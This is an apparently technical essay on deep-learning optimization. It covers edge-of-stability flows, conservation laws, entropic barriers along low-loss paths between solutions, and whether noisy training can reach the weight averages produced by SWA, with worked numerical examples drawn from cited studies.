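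In 2026, Berthier derived the central flow as the limit of gradient descent when the valley walls become very steep compared with the floor. The derivation is not a proof, and he notes artificial examples where the prediction fails. In *Rod Flow* (2026), Regis and Chewi instead followed the midpoint of each pair of consecutive iterates, which is a weight average of only two points. This midpoint moves with the mean of the slopes at the two iterates. In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), they derived both descriptions from a single function and extended the central flow to momentum and to Adam, a widely used relative of SGD. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds a correction. It reports that once several curvatures are at the edge, the largest one settles somewhat above 2/α, so the averaged path stays within the limit only approximately.

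### Are SWA averages within the limit?

For short averages of training without batch noise, the answer is probably yes, or nearly so. But SWA averages over a long stretch of a run that has batch noise. The region within the curvature limit also may not be convex, so the mean of many points inside it can lie outside. The two-step cycle, with a curvature of 10 at each end and 25 in the middle, is an extreme case.

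Batch noise also lowers the limit on full-data curvature below 2/α, where α is the learning rate. Suppose half the batches have a curvature of zero and half have a curvature of 30, all with the same minimum. The average curvature is 15, which is below the limit of 20 for a learning rate of 0.1. But while the weight stays put on half the steps, each of the others moves it to the opposite side of the minimum and twice as far away, so its distance from the minimum grows without bound. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) therefore replaces full-data curvature with "batch sharpness", the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches. In *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability* (2024), the learning rate times the largest full-data curvature of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR stayed below 2 at all but the largest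 learning rate.

The curvatures that Kaddour and colleagues measured can't be used to test the limit, because they are for single batches from runs without a fixed learning rate. For a rough comparison, Izmailov and colleagues used a constant learning rate of 0.01 for the Wide ResNet, which would put the limit at 200 without momentum and 380 with the usual amount. The curvature of 265 at the SWA point on CIFAR-100 is between these two values, so it would not clearly exceed the limit.

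In one case, averaging may have moved the weights into a region that training avoids. On RTE, a small language task, the SWA solution was closer than the baseline to a sharp rise in the loss, and it scored 0.23 ± 0.20 points lower, a drop barely larger than its error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that large steps may have carried the optimizer past or around sharper solutions, and that averaging then pulled the weights back towards them. This explanation is a guess based on a plot of the loss along one line.

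Even where the sharpness limit does keep gradient descent from the averaged point, lowering the learning rate removes that obstacle but creates another. In the valley example, cutting the rate from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the limit from 6.7 to 20, so the weights start moving downstream again towards a sharper region with lower loss. A run with a decaying learning rate can move away from the averaged point in this way, because it no longer has to stay in such a flat region. I expect this to matter more for SWA than averages that are too sharp.

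### Quantities that descent conserves

A conserved quantity is a function of the weights that training cannot change. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by v and then by u, with a target of 2 for the product:

L(u, v) = ½(uv − 2)²

Let r = uv − 2 be the error. The slope is rv in the direction of u and ru in the direction of v, so under continuous descent u² and v² both change at a rate of −2ruv. Their difference, u² − v², therefore stays fixed.

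Continuous gradient descent from (2, −1) keeps u² − v² at 3 and ends at (2, 1), where uv = 2. The mean of these two points is (2, 0), where u² − v² is 4, so the run can never reach it.

Ordinary steps don't help. A step with learning rate α gives

new u² − v² = (1 − α²r²) · old u² − v²

As long as α|r| is below 1, each step shrinks the quantity without changing its sign. With α = 0.1, the first step from (2, −1) goes to (1.6, −0.2) and lowers the quantity from 3 to 2.52. The run ends near (1.85, 1.08), where the quantity is about 2.24. The quantity is 4 at (2, 0), so steps of this size move it further from that value, and gradient descent still can't reach the point.

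But the function that (2, 0) computes is reachable, even though those weights are not. The point (√3, 0) lies on the continuous path, and its product is also zero, so the two networks give the same output for every input. The mean here is also a bad network, with a loss of 2 compared with zero at the end of the run, so the example illustrates only the principle.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) give the general theory in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*. A function of the weights is a conservation law if its slope is perpendicular to every slope the training loss could have, whatever the data. For the small network, every possible loss slope is a multiple of (v, u), which is perpendicular to (2u, −2v), the slope of u² − v². In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no constant terms, each neuron has one such law, which is the sum of its squared output weights minus the sum of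 its squared input weights. Marcotte and colleagues proved that there are no others. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 79,400 weights but only 100 conserved quantities, so the conservation laws rule out very few directions of movement. For deeper networks, numerical checks on several architectures found no laws beyond the known ones.

These laws are closely tied to the rescaling that can change a ReLU network's curvature but not its function. If a neuron has at least one nonzero input weight and at least one nonzero output weight, rescaling can give its conserved quantity any value. So if every neuron in the averaged network meets this condition, some rescaled version of the network computes the same function and satisfies all the laws of the original run. The laws alone therefore can't prevent gradient descent from reaching that function, though they don't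 guarantee that it would.

For SWA, the mismatch should also be small. For a set of checkpoints in the two-weight example,

value at the mean = mean of the values + variance of v − variance of u

The mismatch is 1 for the points (2, −1) and (2, 1), which are far apart, but only 0.01 for the closer points (2, 0.9) and (2, 1.1).

Marcotte and colleagues note that the conservation laws hold only approximately with discrete steps and random batches, and weight decay steadily shrinks the conserved quantities. Suppose the two-weight network has two training examples, with targets of 1 and 3. Near uv = 2, the residual on each batch is about 1 or −1, so a learning rate of 0.1 removes about 1% of u² − v² per step, and less than 1% of it remains after 500 steps. In larger networks, a step can increase a neuron's conserved quantity as well as shrink it. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) extends the theory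 to training with momentum. Conservation laws are the clearest proof that an average can lie off every path from a given start, but they are a poor explanation of why SWA works.

### Training the midpoint directly

All three obstacles depend on the training rule, and a different rule can aim for the middle of a region from the start. Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, trained whole lines of networks. They began with two sets of random weights, ω₁ and ω₂. For each batch, they drew a random t between 0 and 1, computed the loss of the network at

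(1 − t)ω₁ + tω₂

and used its slope to update both ends, scaled by 1 − t for ω₁ and by t for ω₂. A penalty on the squared cosine between ω₁ and ω₂ kept the ends from pointing in similar directions. The same procedure works for a triangle or a higher-dimensional simplex with m corners. In a layerwise variant, they drew a separate random position for each layer.

The two ends of the line start from unrelated random weights, which would normally lead to a high loss barrier between them. Training prevents this by lowering the loss along the line. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the ends finished about 127 apart in weight space, compared with 173 for two independently trained networks.

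Wortsman and colleagues compared the midpoint of a simplex with m corners to an SWA average of m checkpoints on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The layerwise midpoint matched or beat SWA in every case. They suggest that the midpoint may lie closer to the centre of the region, or that training a whole simplex may find a wider region, whereas SWA can only move within the region its run is already in. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 line was slightly less accurate than conventional training after 100 epochs and overtook it only with longer training.

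The changed objective explains how descent can stop at such a midpoint. If m is the midpoint and d the vector from one end to the other, the average loss along a short line is

L(m) + (1/24) dᵀHd, approximately

so training also penalizes curvature along the line. The lopsided valley shows the effect exactly. Lay a line of fixed length 1.1 across it and let descent lower the average loss along the line. The line comes to rest when the loss is equal at both ends, which happens when it runs from −0.1 to 1. Its midpoint is then 0.45, the same weight that averaging found and that ordinary descent passed on its way to zero.

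## Can noisy training travel along the low-loss paths between solutions?

Noisy training probably can't travel the known low-loss paths from one solution to another in a realistic time. The loss stays low along these paths, but the curvature rises in the middle, and noise pushes the weights back towards the flatter ends. Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers and a few kinds of path, so training may be able to follow other paths. The weights keep moving once the loss is low, but mostly by slow diffusion along flat directions.

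### A push that comes from noise

In practice, training settles near one solution and stays there, even when a low-loss path connects it to another. This is surprising because the loss hardly changes along such a path, so noise should carry the weights from one solution to the other and back. Di Carlo and colleagues attribute this settling to the curvature of the loss across the path.

Their model has two weights. Let y be the position along a path and x the position across it, with the loss

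V(x, y) = ½g(y)x²

The loss is zero everywhere on the floor of this valley, where x = 0, and only the steepness of the walls, g(y), changes along it. Suppose the steps are very small and noise of the same strength acts on both weights. This strength is the temperature T, which in SGD is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

On the floor itself, the loss has no slope along the path. But noise keeps x away from zero, and there the slope in y is ½g′(y)x², where g′ is the rate at which the walls steepen. If the walls are steep enough, x settles quickly into a bell curve with variance T/g(y). The average push on y is therefore

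−½g′(y) · T/g(y) = −(T/2) · d/dy ln g(y)

So y moves as if the floor had a loss of its own:

V_eff(y) = (T/2) ln g(y)

This effective loss is lowest where the walls are least steep. (Di Carlo and colleagues write T ln g(y) because their equation for the push leaves out the factor of ½, which doesn't change the push's direction.) With T = 0.01, where g is 4 and grows by 2 per unit of y, x² and the push towards the flatter side both average 0.0025.

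The same push acts at the edge of stability, where it requires a learning rate too high for the curvature. Batch noise produces it at any learning rate.

Physicists call this an entropic force because it depends on how much room the weights have at each point. In the long run, the chance of finding the weights near y is proportional to e^(−V_eff/T), which equals 1/√g(y). Where the walls are four times as steep, there is half as much room between them, so the weights spend half as much time there. The temperature determines how fast the weights drift but doesn't change these odds, because stronger noise increases both the push and the random motion that works against it.

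With many steep directions, the factors multiply. If the curvature doubles in n directions, the weights are 2^(n/2) times less likely to be there.

| Directions in which the curvature doubles | How many times less likely |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 32 |
| 100 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 1,000 | about 10¹⁵⁰ |

A stretch of path where the curvature doubles in 100 directions is therefore an entropic barrier. The loss there is as low as elsewhere on the path, so training could cross it, but a run of a few million steps almost never would. Doubling the curvature in only one direction would hardly affect the chance of crossing.

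### Curvature along the paths

To test whether real paths have such stretches, Di Carlo and colleagues trained copies of Wide ResNet-16-4, a fairly small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, starting each from different random weights. Each copy trained for 200 epochs while the learning rate fell in steps from 0.1 to 0.00016. The researchers then connected pairs of copies using AutoNEB, the path-finding method of Draxler and colleagues.

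They measured the curvature using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, its trace, and the leading part of its spectrum estimated from 1,024 training images. All three were higher inside the paths than at the ends. The spectrum is the most important measure because an entropic barrier requires the loss to become steeper in many directions at once. On the path where they computed it, the whole estimated spectrum shifted upwards.

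The loss showed no barrier, and was often lower inside a path than at its ends. Training to a lower loss can lead to sharper regions, but Di Carlo and colleagues argue that this is not the only reason the curvature rose, because the loss fell only between the first two points of the path and then stayed about constant, while the curvature kept rising.

Their reply doesn't rule out an effect of the path-finding method. The networks at the ends of the path had 200 epochs of noisy training to reach flat regions, while AutoNEB adjusted the networks between them for about 25 epochs. Longer optimization of the path might have made its middle flatter.

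The size of the weights could also contribute to the barrier. In a network with batch normalisation, smaller weights mean higher curvature, and a path between two distant solutions may pass through smaller weights. Di Carlo and colleagues argue that their measurements need no correction for this, because SGD's steps depend on the actual curvature, even where rescaling the weights could change it without changing the function. That is right if the question is how SGD moves. But the effect would change the interpretation of the barrier, since part of it would come from the scale of the weights rather than from the functions the networks compute.

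### Putting a network on the path

To test the push itself, Di Carlo and colleagues next placed networks at several points on one of the paths and trained them with SGD. Without correction, the networks soon drifted off the path in other directions, so the researchers moved them back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps.

Moving the network back after every step would have removed the effect. In the two-weight model, the loss has no slope in y when the network is on the floor. The first noisy step moves the network up a wall, and the slope pushes it along the path only from the second step on. Even 15 steps are too few for some directions, because the displacement in a direction of curvature h needs about 1/(αh) steps to reach its full spread, where α is the learning rate. At the learning rate of 0.02 used in most of these runs, only directions with a curvature above about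 3 reach full spread within 15 steps. The experiment may therefore understate the push from moderately curved directions.

With a batch size of 16, the networks drifted back to the nearest end of the path, and those that started deeper inside took longer. Close to that end, they moved towards a higher loss, whereas ordinary descent along the path would have taken them further in. This is the best evidence that noise causes the drift.

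An entropic force can move the weights along the low-loss paths between solutions if the temperature T is high enough. In the model, a stretch of path where the curvature halves in 100 directions lowers the effective loss by 50T ln 2, or about 35T. Noise will carry the weights along that stretch as long as the real loss rises by less than this amount.

The drift also depended on the noise in the expected way. It was faster with smaller batches and with higher learning rates. The learning-rate effect remained even when the researchers measured time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so larger steps alone could not explain it. Adam and SGD with Nesterov momentum, a variant of ordinary momentum, both produced a stronger drift than plain SGD.

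The measured time for a network to drift back grew roughly exponentially with batch size, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the model. If the push is proportional to the temperature, doubling the batch size should only double the time. The rise in loss may explain part of the difference. Suppose noise pushes a network outwards with a force of 3 and the slope of the loss pulls it inwards with a force of 1. Doubling the batch size halves the outward force to 1.5, so the net push falls from 2 to 0.5 and the drift takes four times as long.

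These runs show that noise pushes a network out of the interior of one particular path. An unrestricted run leaves that path, but it might still reach the other solution by another route. Nobody knows how many such routes a real network has, but a large enough number could compensate for how narrow each one is. If a crossing involved 50 independent choices between two equally good detours, there would be about 10¹⁵ routes, enough to cancel the barrier in the example.

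Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that the way AutoNEB selects paths may bias their results. They also say that noise makes a crossing "statistically extremely unlikely", though not impossible. This conclusion is reasonable for the paths they examined, but applying it to other paths is an extrapolation.

Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, describe another method for finding paths. It builds a path from a straight line and ten sine waves, then adjusts the waves to lower the total loss at 50 points. They applied it to four small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For three of the four, the loss peaked lower on paths between SGD solutions than on paths between solutions from a method without batch noise. They measured only the loss. Measuring the curvature along their paths would directly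 test whether the sharp middles come from AutoNEB.

Not every description of the loss landscape accounts for entropic barriers yet. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write that connected low-loss regions make exploration easier for noisy training, which would follow if the loss alone determined how training moves.

### Curvature between runs that split late

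Two independently trained networks are an extreme case. Di Carlo and colleagues also studied pairs of networks that shared the first k epochs of training, following the splitting procedure of Frankle and colleagues. They measured the loss and the largest curvature along the straight line between the two trained networks, then divided the highest value of each quantity by its lowest.

For ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 that split early, the loss varied more along the line than the curvature did. For later splits, the curvature varied more, because the loss peak shrank quickly as k grew while the curvature peak persisted to larger k. The researchers found the same pattern on CIFAR-100. They suggest that differences in loss first lead a run into a region, and entropic forces later narrow down where in that region it ends.

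On these lines, peaks in curvature outlast peaks in loss, but it is still unclear whether they are strong enough to hold a run in place. The researchers reported only the largest eigenvalue, and by the formula, doubling the curvature in one direction makes a place only 1.4 times less likely. Many other directions may have become steeper too, as they did on the AutoNEB path, but the largest eigenvalue doesn't measure them. The researchers also ran no projected training on these lines.

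### When the noise is not uniform

The formula (T/2) ln g assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction. Real batch noise is usually much stronger in steep directions than in flat ones, which changes the size of the effect.

*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya et al., 2026) started 50 SGD runs from the same trained point of a language model with 6.6 million weights and measured how far the runs spread along the 20 steepest directions. In each direction, the spread grew to a certain width and then stopped. This width hardly depended on the curvature, and its square was proportional to the learning rate. With uniform noise, the spread would have been smaller in steeper directions.

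If the variance s² across the path is the same at every curvature, the average push on y becomes −½s²g′(y). Adding up all the steep directions gives the effective loss

V_eff = ½s² (g₁ + g₂ + …)

The sum of the curvatures has replaced the sum of their logarithms. This new sum is close to the trace of the Hessian, one of the quantities that Di Carlo and colleagues found to rise inside their paths. Nitanda and colleagues' blurred loss contains a similar penalty. Noise of this kind also produces less random motion along the flat path to counter the push, so a sharp middle should be even harder to reach than the uniform model suggests. The factor of 10¹⁵ illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for a real network.

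Ignashin and colleagues warn that when the curvature differs between batches, the small-step approximation behind the two-weight model can predict a stable spread even though the real spread of SGD grows exponentially. Di Carlo and colleagues measured the drift in actual SGD steps, so their measurement doesn't depend on this approximation, but calculated barrier heights do.

An exactly solvable example shows the push without any approximation about paths. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. The correct output equals the input, but the training labels contain random errors. Apart from a constant, the average loss is

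(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Every point where w₁w₂ = 1 is equally good, and together these points form two curves. On them, the average squared slope on a single example is

4(w₁² + w₂²)

This is twice the largest curvature, and both are lowest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

With a learning rate of 0.01 and one example per batch, SGD fell quickly onto one of the curves and then drifted slowly along it, ending at (1, 1) or (−1, −1) depending on where it had started. Without noise, it would have stopped where it first reached the curve. Here noise carries training a long way along a low-loss path, but only towards the flatter end. To follow a path whose curvature rises and then falls between two flat solutions, training would have to move towards higher curvature for the first half.

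In larger versions of this network, with matrices in place of the two numbers, the solution that SGD moves toward depends on the label errors. If the errors have 16 times as much variance in one coordinate as in another, the theory predicts that the first layer stretches one coordinate twice as much as the other. Networks trained with SGD closely matched such predictions. But the trace of the Hessian is lowest when the layer stretches all coordinates equally, so SGD had moved to where the noise in the slope was weakest, not to the flattest place. High curvature inside a path is therefore a good sign of an entropic barrier only if the noise is also stronger there. The projected runs are valuable because they include the real noise, whatever its structure.

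### Slow movement at the bottom

Even with an entropic barrier, the weights can still move in directions where neither the loss nor the curvature changes much. Several studies have measured this movement.

In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018) trained four networks at a constant learning rate, most of them until long after they classified every training image correctly. They measured how far the weights moved between two points in training. At first the loss hardly changed. It then fell, and the longer a network had trained, the longer its weights took to move a given distance. Once the loss was near zero, this slowing stopped, and the weights kept diffusing at a rate that depended on how much batch noise remained. The deepest network, a ResNet-18, did not train long enough to reach this last stage cleanly.

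Physicists see similar slowing in glass, whose molecules remain trapped for long periods. Baity-Jesi and colleagues found little sign of trapping in their large networks. One network had a very wide hidden layer, so theory suggests its loss should have no barriers, but it slowed down in the same way. They concluded that the slowing comes from a growing number of flat directions. When they cut this network to ten hidden neurons, its loss no longer reached zero, and its weights did move like the molecules in glass.

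Di Carlo and colleagues cite this work as evidence that training rarely explores the paths between solutions, but the work measured the weights' continuing movement. The two findings are compatible, because the weights could diffuse a long way across one flat region without approaching another solution.

Ignashin and colleagues' measurements fit this picture. The spread of the runs levelled off in steep directions. In nearly flat directions, their theory predicts that variance grows in proportion to the number of steps, so moving ten times as far takes a hundred times as many steps. The variance gained per step is also proportional to the square of the learning rate, so diffusion becomes very slow once the rate has decayed. They confirmed the split between confined and diffusing directions in a very small language model, but their test with 6.6 million weights covered only steep directions.

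The results of Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, at first seem to be evidence against confinement. They trained small fully connected networks to separate odd from even digits, then replaced batch noise with uniform noise, the kind the two-weight model assumes. Networks with enough weights to fit all the data diffused freely at every temperature tested, without even temporary confinement.

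The choice of loss probably explains this. These networks used a hinge loss, which is exactly zero once the network classifies every training example correctly by a sufficient margin. The slope and curvature there are both zero, so there is no entropic force. The cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier never reaches zero and keeps some curvature. The smaller networks, whose loss stayed above zero, also showed no period of trapping followed by escape. Kerr Winter and Janssen suggest that the low-loss regions are too irregular to have a typical size or escape time. This is evidence against a landscape of many similar cages, but it doesn't rule out a few narrow passages.

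Diffusion also needs noise, and noise can disappear near very flat points. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, an online article, examines this with networks of one or two weights. It calls a point degenerate if the curvature there is zero in at least one direction. In one experiment, a flat-floored valley with curved walls led to a point that was flat in every direction. SGD zigzagged between the walls and moved towards that point, as expected from the entropic force, but it slowed down sharply and never quite arrived. A second valley had a floor with no curvature along or across it. Batch noise vanished on this floor, and SGD stayed wherever it first landed.

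In the one-weight experiments, SGD also tended to move towards flatter places. At a high enough learning rate, it jumped over a loss barrier from a sharp minimum to a flat one, but no run escaped from a flat minimum to an even flatter one. The sharpness of the starting point mattered more for escape than the height of the barrier. These models are tiny, but they suggest two reasons why training can stay near a flat solution. There is little noise at the solution to push the weights out, and noise pushes them back when they enter sharper surroundings.

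### Moves between valleys stop early

Early in training, a run can still change valleys. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tracked these changes in a small network trained on MNIST. At many points in an SGD run, they copied the network and trained the copy using the full dataset at each step. Without batch noise, the copy descended into whichever valley the run was in at that moment.

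For each pair of finished copies, they divided the number of test images that both misclassified by the number that at least one misclassified. Copies from early in the run often made quite different mistakes, but copies from after a certain point, which the researchers call the freezing time, all made very similar ones. The run had apparently stopped changing valleys by then. In most settings, the freezing time came no later than when the network first classified every training image correctly.

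Until then, later copies ended in flatter places and had a lower test loss. Yang and colleagues varied the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting. A higher ratio of learning rate to batch size, which makes training noisier, delayed the freezing, as measured in steps multiplied by the learning rate. The final solutions of these noisier runs were also more spread out and, on average, flatter.

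Their explanation involves real barriers in the loss. In their model, two valleys of equal depth separate as training proceeds. The ridge between them rises while both valleys become flatter. The noise is proportional to the curvature, so it weakens at the same time. For a valley of curvature h behind a ridge of height ΔL, the escape rate is roughly proportional to

√h · e^(−ΔL/(Δh))

where Δ measures the overall strength of the noise. Take a ridge for which ΔL/Δ is 20. With a curvature of 4, the exponent is −5, and with a curvature of 2 it is −10, so a run leaves the sharper valley about 210 times as often. If both valleys then flatten to a curvature of 1, the exponent becomes −20. Escape from the valley that had a curvature of 4 is now about 6.5 million times rarer, although the ridge is no higher than before.

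Freezing is therefore a different obstacle from the entropic barrier of Di Carlo and colleagues, which lies on a path with no ridge and exists because the curvature is higher in the middle. A path around the ridge could avoid freezing and still run into an entropic barrier. The timing of freezing agrees with the splitting experiments, in which copies of a ResNet-20 stayed linearly connected if they split after only 3% of training.

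Similar mistakes are only indirect evidence that two networks lie in the same valley, because networks in different valleys can also make them. Most of the measurements come from one small network on an easy task, although Yang and colleagues also tested a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They also kept the learning rate constant. Raising it late in training would strengthen the noise again and could restart the moves, as apparently happened in Fort and Jastrzebski's experiments, where high cyclical learning rates made the averaged network perform badly.

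## Is an averaged point separated by barriers from the checkpoints it combines?

In the runs measured so far, no loss barrier separates an averaged point from its checkpoints. The loss between two checkpoints of one run usually falls towards the midpoint. An entropic barrier, where the loss stays low but the curvature rises, is harder to rule out because nobody seems to have measured the curvature between SWA's checkpoints and their mean. The idea that such barriers keep training away from SWA solutions is still a conjecture, and part of it fits poorly with how SWA works.

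### What the conjecture claims

Di Carlo and colleagues found high curvature in the middle of low-loss paths between trained networks, and noise that pushed training back towards the ends. They suggest that SWA may combine minima that lie in the same low-loss valley but are effectively separated by entropic barriers. In that case, the averaged solution "cannot be easily found by diffusive optimization dynamics" on the valley floor. Their experiments did not include averaged networks, and they call for an analysis of how averaged solutions are connected.

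Nobody appears to have published such a test as of December 2026. *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, a 2026 ICML talk about training runs that fork from a shared start, also gives curvature a central role, but the barriers it analyzes are in the loss.

The conjecture makes two claims, that barriers separate the checkpoints from one another and that training would struggle to find their mean. The first claim is doubtful for SWA, because a single noisy run visited all the checkpoints in turn. If the run went from one checkpoint to the next in an epoch, its path can't contain a barrier that training almost never crosses. Such a barrier could still block the way back, since noise moves weights from sharp regions to flat ones much more easily than the reverse. The first claim is more plausible for methods that average separate runs.

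The second claim could still hold if the run went around a sharp region and the mean lies inside it. If the mean is sharper than the checkpoints, noise creates an entropic force that pushes training away from it. If the mean is flatter, and the curvature falls steadily on the way in, that force points towards the mean, and only the small volume around the centre keeps training out. A sharp rim could also surround a flat centre. Noise would then keep training out, but it would also stop a run that started inside from leaving.

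### Sharper than what?

Existing measurements seem to conflict. Di Carlo and colleagues found that the middle of a path was sharper than its ends. Izmailov and colleagues found that the SWA solution was flatter than a conventionally trained network, while Kaddour and colleagues found it flatter on one task and about equally sharp on another.

But the SWA studies compared the mean with a conventionally trained network, whereas the conjecture requires a comparison with the checkpoints. The curvature at the checkpoints can differ a lot from that at the conventional network, because a high learning rate keeps training out of sharp regions and curvature often rises once the rate falls. In Kaddour and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs, the largest curvature was 265 at the mean and 673 at the conventional network. If the checkpoints had a curvature of 150, a hypothetical figure, the mean would be flatter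 than the conventional network but sharper than the checkpoints, and the SWA results would not conflict with the conjecture. Measuring the actual curvature at the checkpoints would take little work.

The two kinds of study also examined paths in different directions. Di Carlo and colleagues connected finished networks, trained until the learning rate had fallen almost to zero. Little noise remained in their steep directions, so the networks probably differed mostly along the valley floor. SWA's checkpoints come from a high learning rate and are scattered up the valley walls, so a line between two of them also crosses the valley. The loss dips along such a line, but the curvature may hardly change. In an exactly quadratic bowl, the curvature is constant, so there is no entropic force.

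The amount of shared training matters too. The networks at the ends of the curved paths shared none, so SWA would not work on them. The copies that split partway through training are a closer comparison. Some of them split late enough that the peak in loss between them was gone, but a peak in curvature remained. SWA's checkpoints usually share the first three quarters of a run, and each is trained from the one before. The splitting experiments don't show whether a peak would remain between checkpoints this closely related.

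The researchers also measured curvature differently. Kaddour and colleagues measured only the largest value, but an entropic barrier depends on many directions at once. For example, one point might have a curvature of 200 in one direction and 1 in a thousand others, while a second has 100 in one direction and 1.5 in the others. The largest curvature is half as high at the second point, but under uniform noise the weights are about 10⁸⁸ times less likely to be there. The trace would show the difference, since it rises from 1,200 to 1,600. However, Izmailov and colleagues' test in random directions roughly tracks the trace, and it also favored the mean over the conventional network, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole conflict.

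The choice of path could also matter. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) combines the curve-finding method of Garipov and colleagues with sharpness-aware minimization to look for a path whose surroundings also have low loss. If one path between two solutions has a sharp middle but another has a flat one, the barrier is a feature of the first path and doesn't separate the solutions.

### Averaging shortens the weights

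The mean of several weight vectors is usually shorter than the vectors themselves, and in many networks this alone raises the curvature. Batch normalisation makes a network's output independent of the scale of the weights in the layers before it. For a loss f that doesn't depend on the scale of the weights at all,

f(aw) = f(w) for every a > 0

Differentiating both sides twice with respect to w gives

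a²∇²f(aw) = ∇²f(w)

where ∇²f is the Hessian. Curvature is therefore inversely proportional to the squared length of the weights, as Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, also derive.

Now take two checkpoints u and v of equal length r, with cosine c between them. The squared length of their mean is

‖(u + v)/2‖² = (r² + r² + 2cr²)/4 = r²(1 + c)/2

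If two checkpoints have length r and the cosine between them is 0.5, their mean has squared length 0.75r². The curvature at the mean is then 1/0.75 times that at the checkpoints, an increase of a third, provided that the mean's direction is as sharp as theirs. For n checkpoints of length r with cosine c between every pair, the mean's squared length is r²(c + (1 − c)/n).

| Cosine between checkpoints | Curvature at the mean of 2 | Curvature at the mean of 20 |
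|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.005 times | 1.01 times |
| 0.9 | 1.05 times | 1.10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.90 times |
| 0 | 2 times | 20 times |

A cosine of 0.5 does occur within a single run. Li, Lyu and Arora trained a PreResNet32 on CIFAR-10 for thousands of epochs and found that the distance between checkpoints was about the same as the average length of the weight vectors, 39. Two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.5 when the distance between them equals that length. But checkpoints one epoch apart should be much closer together, so the effect is probably small in ordinary SWA.

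The one-third increase in curvature applies to every curved direction. Under uniform noise, an increase of this size in 100 directions makes a place about 1.8 million times less likely. Shorter weights could therefore create a substantial entropic barrier on a path between distant solutions.

Di Carlo and colleagues did not correct for the length of the weights, partly because rescaling the weights creates no slope in the loss. That is correct, but noise still changes the length. In a scale-invariant network, the slope is always perpendicular to the weights, so by Pythagoras' theorem every gradient step makes them slightly longer. Weight decay shortens them, and the two effects eventually balance. If a run starts from a mean that is too short, its weights grow. Li, Lyu and Arora's equation for the length implies that this growth takes roughly 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, with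 a typical weight decay of 0.0005 and no momentum.

This growth moves the weights straight outward, to a longer copy of the mean that computes the same function, rather than back to either checkpoint. But in the experiment that measured the entropic push, the researchers repeatedly moved the network back to the nearest point on the path. If the weights are shorter in the middle of the path, moving the network back turns some of the outward growth into movement towards the nearer end. This could explain part of the measured drift, but it is hard to know how much without the lengths of the weights along the path.

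The researchers could easily remove the effect by scaling up each normalised layer's weights along the path to match their norm at the endpoints before measuring the curvature. Any peak that remained would separate networks that compute different functions.

The length of the weight vector also affects the SWA measurements. The mean is shorter than its checkpoints, which should make it look sharper, but Izmailov and colleagues still found it flatter than the conventional network, possibly because the conventional network's weights were even shorter. If they were not, the raw measurements understate how flat the mean's direction is.

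### The line between checkpoints

The same PreResNet32 run is good evidence against loss barriers over long distances. Averaging any two checkpoints from the run raised test accuracy by about two percentage points, and this continued for around ten times the usual training budget. The distance between checkpoints also kept growing with the time between them, instead of levelling off as it would on a fixed shell. The run evidently kept moving through a very large region where averaging worked. However, this is one run of one network, and test accuracy measures training loss only indirectly.

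For language models, the most detailed evidence comes from *Extra-Merge*. Zhou and colleagues found that the midpoint between neighboring checkpoints of GPT-2 Small has a lower loss than either checkpoint, while the loss between successive averages falls steadily. They then examined the shape of the path the averages follow. Each average combined eight checkpoints, and every save produced a new average.

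Zhou and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. For five successive averages, this direction accounted for more than 94% of the variance, in models from 124 million to 2 billion weights. The unaveraged checkpoints were much more spread out. With 16 averages, the share stayed above 80% as long as each average covered more than four checkpoints. They conclude that averaging reveals a nearly straight line of descent.

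These percentages don't show that the averages are moving in any particular direction. Neighboring averages share seven of their eight checkpoints, so each move from one average to the next has nearly the same direction as the move before. If the checkpoints followed a random walk with no preferred direction in a space with many dimensions, about 96% of the variance of five such averages would lie along one line, and about 84% for 16. Zhou and colleagues argue that smoothing a random walk would leave its points in a round cloud, but successive points of a random walk don't form a round cloud even before smoothing.

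The results from moving beyond the latest average are more convincing. The team took the main direction of the last four averages and moved the newest one further along it in steps, each a tenth of the distance the averages had last covered. They stopped when the validation loss rose above its starting value and kept the best point. With no further training, this gave a lower loss than plain averaging in GPT-2 and LLaMA models of several sizes. It still helped late in learning-rate decay, when plain averaging no longer did. A random direction in a space of hundreds of millions of dimensions would almost certainly not have lowered the loss.

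The latest checkpoint of Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion weights, scored an average of 56.88 over four benchmarks. The plain average of checkpoints scored 57.07, and the extrapolated model scored 57.47. The team used those same scores to decide how far to extrapolate, so the extrapolated model's gain over the plain average is probably somewhat inflated.

In these runs, no barrier separates the average from the checkpoints it combines, and the loss still slopes downward there in the direction training was already heading. *Trajectory Soup* reports that there can be no barrier even between branches from separate runs. When Huang and colleagues averaged the checkpoints within each of two branches and then interpolated between the two averages, the validation loss fell below that of both.

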